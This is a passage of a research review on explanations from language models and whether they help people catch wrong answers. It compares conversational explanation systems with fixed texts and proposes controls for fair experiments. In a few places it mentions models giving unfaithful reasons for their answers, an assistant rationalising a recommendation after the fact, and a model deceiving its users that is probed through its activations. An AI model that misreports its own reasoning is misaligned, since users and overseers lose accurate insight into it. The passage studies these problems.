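An older study suggests that a wrong explanation can also undo the benefit of good evidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check claims written to fool readers, some with Wikipedia passages and some with explanations by GPT-3.5. On claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people were right 54% of the time with the passages, 35% with the explanation, 43% with both, and 49% with neither. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanations. With only 16 people per group, the difference between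 35% and 43% could be chance, but the evidence clearly did not cancel out the wrong explanation.

### Pointing out contradictions

Some wrong explanations contradict themselves. For example, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions were accidental and appeared in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so those questions may have been easier to judge for other reasons. Si and colleagues also found that when people recognized an explanation as wrong, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself.

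Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. Zhu and colleagues tried something similar with their language-model judges. A model compared each justification with other answers to the same question and rewrote it to flag where they disagreed. This raised v_bal by 0.02–0.08 on maths problems but did not help consistently on factual questions. On those, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones, which raised v_bal by 0.03–0.09. Rewriting justifications in simpler language or a clearer format did not reliably help. The judges needed new information about where the errors were. Nobody has yet tested these rewritten justifications on people.

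### Arguing both sides

Si and colleagues also showed participants two arguments by GPT-3.5 for each claim, one that it was true and one that it was false. When the ordinary explanation was wrong, seeing both arguments raised participants' accuracy from 35% to 56%. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because GPT-3.5 could write a convincing case for the wrong side. In one example, it made up a baseball manager's place in the all-time rankings.

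These figures imply that two-sided arguments improve overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 was wrong 22% of the time, so people did better overall with ordinary explanations. Part of the difference may come from the model's verdict rather than the arguments, since only the ordinary explanation included it. Palod and colleagues always showed the model's answer. People in their study accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments, but that difference was well within the margin of error.

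Two-sided arguments therefore make the most sense when errors are common or serious. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, these arguments would probably cause more mistakes than they prevent.

### Asking for a judgment first

Another remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the model's. Researchers call this and similar interruptions *cognitive forcing*. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in single decisions, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did. But three versions of it failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. These versions worked least well for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

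*Beyond AI advice* goes further and hides the AI's answer from the person. The two decide independently, and a tie-breaker decides when they disagree. The paper reports that this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The method requires extra work whenever the two disagree, and it doesn't catch errors that both make. Because it uses no explanation, it's a useful comparison for anyone who claims that an explanation improves decisions.

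### Why ratings can't replace behaviour

Asking people whether they trust an explanation is easier than counting their mistakes, but neither trust (an attitude) nor reliance (a choice) shows whether the answer was right. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses included an explanation but no sources, right answers scored 5.52 out of 7 and wrong answers 5.51. Participants were also slightly more confident after reading the explanations of wrong answers.

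People can judge answers less accurately when they rate an explanation as helpful. When Palod and colleagues' participants found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Wrong answers were more common when the reasoning looked poor, so people's dissatisfaction was a useful sign of error. If a company rewrote the reasoning to earn better ratings, people might lose that sign.

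Ratings sometimes do agree with behaviour. On the LSAT questions, the explanations that helped most also got the highest ratings for clarity and understanding. But a study has to measure behaviour to find out whether they agree. Even the link between trust and reliance is unclear in Warren and colleagues' data. They report that people who trusted the system more followed it more often across all participants (a correlation of 0.43), but less often within each of the three groups. The groups did not differ measurably in trust or reliance, so at least one of these results is probably an error.

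*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measures trust by how much people rely on the model, not by rating scales. Of the counterfactual explanations it tested, only those that gave a range of values rather than a single value clearly increased reliance compared with no explanation. Reliance is better evidence than a questionnaire, but more reliance is an improvement only if people rely more on correct answers.

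### Reasons for the answer or for the model's behaviour

Most of these experiments tested explanations of why an answer is correct, which may differ from the model's actual reasons for giving that answer. These include the explanations in the studies by Kim, Zhu, Si and Marusich, each with colleagues, the LSAT explanations, and Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against. A reader can catch the error about Brazil by dividing 213 million by 430 million, without a faithful explanation of how the model reached its answer.

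Fewer of the explanations described how the model worked. The counterfactuals in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* did, and so did the heat maps that Cohen and colleagues tested on the visual puzzles. The heat maps were no better than the AI's answer alone. Warren and colleagues generated their explanations of the model's certainty with a method that first finds the passages that influence it. A model's written reasoning is harder to classify because it may leave out what decided the answer.

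Readers often don't notice when an explanation fails to show how a model reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine took its responses as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes 56.5% of the time for the model's own reasoning and 83.0% of the time for one-sided arguments that a different model had written after seeing the answer.

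## Testing a conversation against a fixed explanation

Almost every explanation in these experiments was fixed. A customer who reads that the shop doesn't take back opened products that touch the skin may wonder whether a hat counts, and the text doesn't cover that. A chatbot could answer the question, and could also use simpler words for some customers. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, imagine a 72-year-old woman whose health app detects something unusual. When she asks why, the app lists how often she felt tired, her average blood pressure and a score for taking her medication. The figures are accurate, but they confuse her and she never mentions them to her doctor. Mathur and Desai argue that researchers should treat the whole exchange, rather than a single output, as the explanation.

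A conversation also gives the explainer many more chances to be wrong, and nobody can check the answers before the user reads them. Researchers need experiments to find out whether people learn more from a conversation than from a good fixed text, and the results so far are mixed.

### A chatbot that discusses a fixed explanation

In the simplest set-up, a chatbot answers questions about an existing explanation. Suppose LIME has charted how much each word in the review "The parcel came three weeks late" contributed to a classifier's verdict, and the shop's manager asks what the long bar next to "late" means. The chatbot answers from the chart, a description of the method and whatever it learned in training. It never runs the classifier itself, so if the manager asks what the verdict would have been with "early" instead of "late", it can only guess.

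Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, built EMCEE, a chatbot that discusses explanations of image classifiers. In each of five rounds, they had an open model write practice conversations, used a second model to remove turns that looked false, and trained the first model on the rest. The second model judged statements correctly only 79.5% of the time, so some false answers stayed in the training data. Three people rated a sample of EMCEE's answers to users and judged about one in six to be factually wrong, compared with more than one in four for the original model.

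### A system that runs each question on the model

TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues published in 2023, turns each question into a calculation on the subject model. Suppose the subject model predicts diabetes, and a doctor asks what it would predict for patient 12 if her glucose were 20 points lower:

1. A fine-tuned language model translates the question into a command in a fixed grammar, roughly "take patient 12, lower glucose by 20, predict".
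2. A program runs the command on the subject model. Other commands compute feature scores or look for counterfactuals.
3. A template turns the result into a sentence.
4. If the doctor then asks "And why?", the system can reuse the previous choice of patient or the previous operation, because the grammar has special terms for both.

The templates leave no room for invented details. The weak point is the translation in step 1. If the system misunderstands the question, it gives an accurate answer to something the doctor didn't ask. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a conversation in which TalkToModel misinterprets "it" and so gives a wrong final answer. Each new dataset also needs its own grammar and training examples.

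Their system, SimXAI, replaces the translator and the templates with one language model. The model chooses among eleven functions, such as "get the prediction" or "explain why not", fills in the details from the conversation and writes the reply. This makes the system more flexible, but the model can now also misreport a result. In two sets of test conversations, SimXAI chose the right function 92.5% and 96% of the time, and its replies agreed with the function's output 93.6% and 91.5% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, roughly one answer in eight contains at least one of them. Nguyen and colleagues stress that they checked replies only against the function's output, which may itself be wrong about the subject model.

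Thirty people answered questions about the diabetes model using both systems, which ran the same calculations. They got 92.1% right with SimXAI and 59.0% with TalkToModel, and SimXAI took about half as many turns per correct answer. Both systems are conversational, so the study can't show that a conversation works better than a fixed text. Participants could also use the assistant while they answered, so their scores measure how easily they could get information from it, which may be quite different from what they learned about the model.

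### A model that teaches people about itself

In the third set-up, the subject model explains itself and adapts to the person it is talking to. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) calls this *agentic interpretability*. It defines a method as agentic if the model actively helps someone understand it over several turns, keeps track of what that person knows, and uses this to help them understand the model more accurately. Keeping track can be as simple as remembering that the user has never heard of gravitational waves, or as elaborate as maintaining a map of what the user has and hasn't understood.

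Kim, Hewitt and colleagues contrast this with *inspective* methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which examine the model's internals. They mainly argue that people risk falling behind as models learn things that no person knows. Earlier researchers extracted chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues imagine a language model that teaches such ideas as a good tutor would, by finding out what a player already understands, setting puzzles just beyond it and answering questions. Without information about the reader, an explainer has to guess what to include or include everything.

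These examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment. Its proposal is also the least well grounded of the three set-ups, because the answers rest only on the model's account of itself. The paper acknowledges that models have little insight into why they do well at some tasks and badly at others. A model could therefore give unfaithful reasons at any point in the conversation, as models did for single answers in the tests with planted cues.

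Adapting to the user can make such reasons more convincing. Mathur and Desai describe a travel assistant that recommends a destination with family-friendly parks. When the user asks why, it replies that he mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He did mention both, but he can't tell whether they influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant picked them out of the conversation afterwards to justify it.

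Kim, Hewitt and colleagues make three concessions:

- A conversation may miss important behaviour. It covers whatever the user and the model happen to discuss, while a search through the model's components can at least aim to be complete.
- The method suits cooperative models. For a model that may be deceiving its users, they recommend inspective methods.
- The user's replies are part of the method, which they call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two people who start with the same question will have different conversations, so it is hard to repeat a run, compare two methods or isolate the effect of one change.

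Researchers could question a model while changing its activations, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery, and compare what it reports with what they changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with the known changes, and it might contradict itself even in an ordinary long conversation. But a model that is wrong about itself will contradict itself too, and a consistent story may still be false. Comparing reports with known changes is more useful than looking for contradictions because it gives researchers something outside the conversation to check against.

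To address the problem of repetition, they suggest that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which the user can correct and other people can read. The summary gives reviewers a fixed set of claims to test, but it doesn't make the conversation repeatable, because the next user will end up with a different summary. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, expect AI agents in critical settings to need verifiable logs. A full log would be just as valuable here, because an auditor could see exactly what a user read, including anything the summary left out.

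Kim, Hewitt and colleagues also propose using language models as stand-ins for users during development, which carries the risks already described for simulated readers. For the final test, they want people to predict the model's behavior on new cases. For instance, a user who has learned from the model that it rates flowery answers higher should be able to predict which new answers it will rate highly.

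Researchers can randomly assign pupils to tutoring or to a textbook and compare their exam results, even though no two lessons with a human tutor are the same. They could test conversations with a model against a fixed explanation in the same way, even though those conversations can't be repeated exactly. They would have to keep the model's version, its instructions and the test constant.

### Three comparisons with fixed material

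In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to each judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw a model's prediction and could change their decision. The model was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The other four could also look at five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the applicant's details. Of these four groups, one used a dashboard with tabs, two used chatbots with buttons, and one could type any question to a chatbot built on GPT-4. One of the button chatbots also steered people back to the features behind their own first decision.

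| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Button chatbot | Button chatbot with steering | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model or in how accurate their decisions were. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the conversational interface can give users a better understanding than the dashboard. All the explanations made people abandon right answers more often, and the GPT-4 chatbot did so significantly more than the dashboard, although its users spent almost twice as long on the study.

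The GPT-4 group also did worst on what He and colleagues call objective understanding. They asked people which three features had most influenced their own decisions and compared the answers with the SHAP ranking. A person who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score, so the result is weak evidence that the chatbot damaged understanding. The figures for how often people abandoned right answers are easier to interpret, though the model was wrong on only three of the ten applications. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their registered plan.

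*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test of learning. Its 42 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. The model had learned some implausible patterns, such as more rentals in high wind. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the model's predictions. One group could also ask a chatbot about the charts, while the other had a page of questions and answers on the same topics.

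Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback. They then predicted new cases without the chatbot or the page, and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong:

| | Chatbot | Written answers | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model correct | 0.50 | 0.47 | .63 |
| Weak points identified | 0.34 | 0.31 | .55 |
| Average error of predictions, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | .64 |

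Both groups beat the model's average error of 120.6, though they may have done so through common sense and the feedback. The chatbot made no detectable difference. The reported test implies a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the first row, so the chatbot could have raised scores by as much as 15 points or lowered them by as much as 9. Kruschel and colleagues' claim that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result, because the differences were so small, is therefore too strong. Many participants also made little use of the help they had, which limited how much the chatbot could teach them.

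Zhang and colleagues did find a large benefit. They showed 60 people explanations of three image classifiers that gave identical answers on five pictures. The explanations, made with LIME, SHAP or one of two similar methods, marked the parts of each picture that influenced each classifier's answers. Participants had to use the explanations to work out which classifier would be most accurate on other pictures. Then 20 people talked to EMCEE, 20 talked to the model the researchers had built it from, and 20 reread the explanation and its description for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations. Afterwards everyone took the test again.

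Averaged over the four explanation methods, accuracy rose from 46% to 67% with EMCEE, from 46% to 54% with the original model, and from 45% to 47% with rereading. Differences in time can't explain these results, but differences in information might. About a quarter of the questions people asked the chatbots were about basics, such as "What is a deep learning model?" The rereading group presumably had the same questions, but it had no text that answered them. A page of answers like the one in the bicycle study might have helped that group just as much. Accuracy gains also differed more between the two chatbots than between the weaker chatbot and rereading, which suggests that the quality of the answers mattered at least as much as being able to ask. Each group had 20 people, so all of these differences are imprecise.

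The test was fairly narrow because Zhang and colleagues chose pictures on which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible-looking explanations, so people could do well by learning to recognise a sensible one. In real models, greater accuracy doesn't always come with more sensible-looking explanations, as the newsgroup classifier showed. Participants' average trust in the explanations also rose from 4.1 to 5.0 out of 7 after they talked to EMCEE, even though about one in six of its answers was wrong.

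### Does it help to track what the user knows?

Supporters of agentic interpretability expect a model to teach better if it keeps track of what the learner understands. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) tested this with general topics instead of a model's own behaviour. In the study, 277 people talked to Llama 3.1, a large open model, for up to 15 minutes about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto. Some talked to a model instructed only to explain the topic, while the others talked to one also instructed to find gaps in their knowledge and adjust its explanations to fill them.

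The second version asked more questions to check people's understanding. People rated it higher for this kind of teaching, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.7 for the simple version, and stayed in the conversation about a minute longer. But they didn't learn measurably more, answering 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 75.1% for the simple version. The margin of error is about 4 points, so a large average benefit is unlikely. Both groups felt they understood the topic much better than before, but no group read a fixed text, so we can't tell from this study whether either conversation was better than an encyclopedia article.

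One reason may be that the model detected confusion but didn't respond to it well. In the 14 conversations where people signalled that they hadn't understood something, the model's next explanations were about 14–15% easier for sleep and black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto, on a standard index of reading difficulty. Participants who explained things back to the model tended to score slightly better, perhaps because explaining helps, or because people who have understood a topic are more willing to explain it.

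This was a 2024 model with a short set of instructions, and a current one might adapt much better. But this is another case where ratings rose without any gain in test scores.

### Correcting a misreading

A conversation, unlike a fixed text, can also reveal that someone has misread an explanation. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people about three kinds of explanation of a credit model. The participants mostly read correctly what an explanation showed, but when they wanted to know something it didn't show, they made up a rule. One kind of chart showed how an applicant's score would change if one detail, such as the rate of on-time payments, went up or down. All nine tried to tell from the shape of the curves which detail had mattered most to the current score, which these charts can't show.

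Showing people more explanations didn't reliably help. People given a dashboard with all three tended to stick with their favourite and take any agreement with the others as proof that they had read it correctly. An ordinary chatbot also left many misreadings uncorrected. It answered each question with the right kind of explanation, but never told people why they couldn't answer it from the first chart.

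The researchers then built a chatbot that compares each question with a written list of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says why and then offers one that can. In an online experiment, 316 people saw either feature scores or the curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note, another had a chatbot that pointed out limits but offered no alternative, and the third had the full chatbot. Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

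| "Cannot tell" questions answered correctly | Explanation and note | Chatbot that points out limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People also did better on the questions that the explanation did answer, going from 67.6% to 80.4% with feature scores and the full chatbot. They should have done worse on these if the chatbots had only taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often, so they had evidently learned to tell which questions the explanation answered.

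This is the most convincing benefit in any of these experiments, but it may not require a conversation. The two chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without one, and had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Xuan and colleagues had already written down the limits of each explanation for the chatbot to use. They could have printed that list under the chart, with a guide to which explanation answers each question, and tested it with a fourth group. If the printed list worked as well as the chatbot, it would be cheaper, and someone could check all of it in advance.

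### What a fair comparison needs

The four experiments with a fixed alternative each leave out some controls:

| | Same information in both forms | Equal time | Tested without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes, the same five methods | No | No |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Roughly | 74 minutes on average overall | Yes, on new cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes, on average | Yes, repeating an earlier test |
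| Xuan and colleagues | No | No | Yes, on new cases |

None of the four had a group that read other people's conversations, and none tested people again later.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its managers would understand the review classifier better after talking to a chatbot than after reading a leaflet. The leaflet has to cover the basics, or the chatbot group might score higher only because the leaflet left them out. The shop could hold some trial conversations, collect the questions managers ask most often, and answer them in the leaflet with results from the same calculations the chatbot uses.

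Both groups should have the same time, say 15 minutes. Otherwise the chatbot might help only because people spend longer with it. A chatbot that makes people want to keep learning has an advantage too, but a separate trial without a time limit can measure that effect.

The leaflet can't match every conversation exactly, since some managers will ask things that nobody expected. A third group can deal with this by reading what the chatbot told someone else. Each person in this group gets the complete record of one conversation, so that both people see exactly the same words and only one of them has chosen the questions. With a fourth group that sees no explanation at all, the managers' accuracy at predicting the classifier might look like this:

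| Group | Predictions correct |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 55% |
| Leaflet | 65% |
| Someone else's conversation | 71% |
| Own conversation | 73% |

People who used the chatbot scored 8 points higher than people who read the leaflet, and people who only read a record of a chatbot conversation scored 6 points higher. The shop could therefore get most of the benefit by publishing a few good conversations. If the third group had scored 65%, the same as the leaflet group, the whole advantage would have come from taking part. That could be because people pay more attention when they ask their own questions, or because the answers suit the person who asked. To tell which, the researchers could give some readers a conversation with someone of a similar background and others a conversation with someone very different from them.

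As in other prediction tests, the managers should get new reviews. They should not have access to the chatbot, the leaflet or the records during the test, so that they can't look up the answers. The test should include questions that can't be answered from the explanations, with "cannot tell" as an option, to catch the kind of misreading that Xuan and colleagues found.

A second test a week or two later, again with new reviews, shows whether the knowledge lasts. An advantage right after the conversation might fade if it comes from a few phrases that people still have in mind. An advantage could also appear or grow later if people who had to think of their own questions forget less. Some participants won't come back, and those the chatbot confused may be the most likely to stay away, so the researchers have to report how many returned from each group.

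As a last control, the researchers should save every chatbot reply and check its claims against the classifier, just as they would check a critic's objections. An expert should check general statements about how SHAP works. Without these checks, a chatbot could raise test scores and still leave people with false beliefs that the test didn't cover. The checks also help to explain a poor result, which may mean that the chatbot explained things badly or that managers correctly learned its false claims.

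The leaflet needs the same check only once, but every reply in the conversations needs it. If 250 managers each ask a dozen questions, there are 3,000 replies, so most of the checking has to be automatic, with people checking a random sample. Any closing summaries like those Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest also need checking against both the classifier and the conversation, because the user may still believe an error that the summary leaves out.

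A study with all these controls has to be large. The bicycle study's results imply a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points in people's scores on its questions about the model. With that spread, a study needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 250 per group for a 5-point difference. Detecting the 2-point difference in the example, between having a conversation and reading someone else's, would take nearly 1,600 per group. A study of ordinary size can therefore show whether a chatbot teaches much more than a leaflet, but probably not how much of a small advantage comes from asking one's own questions.
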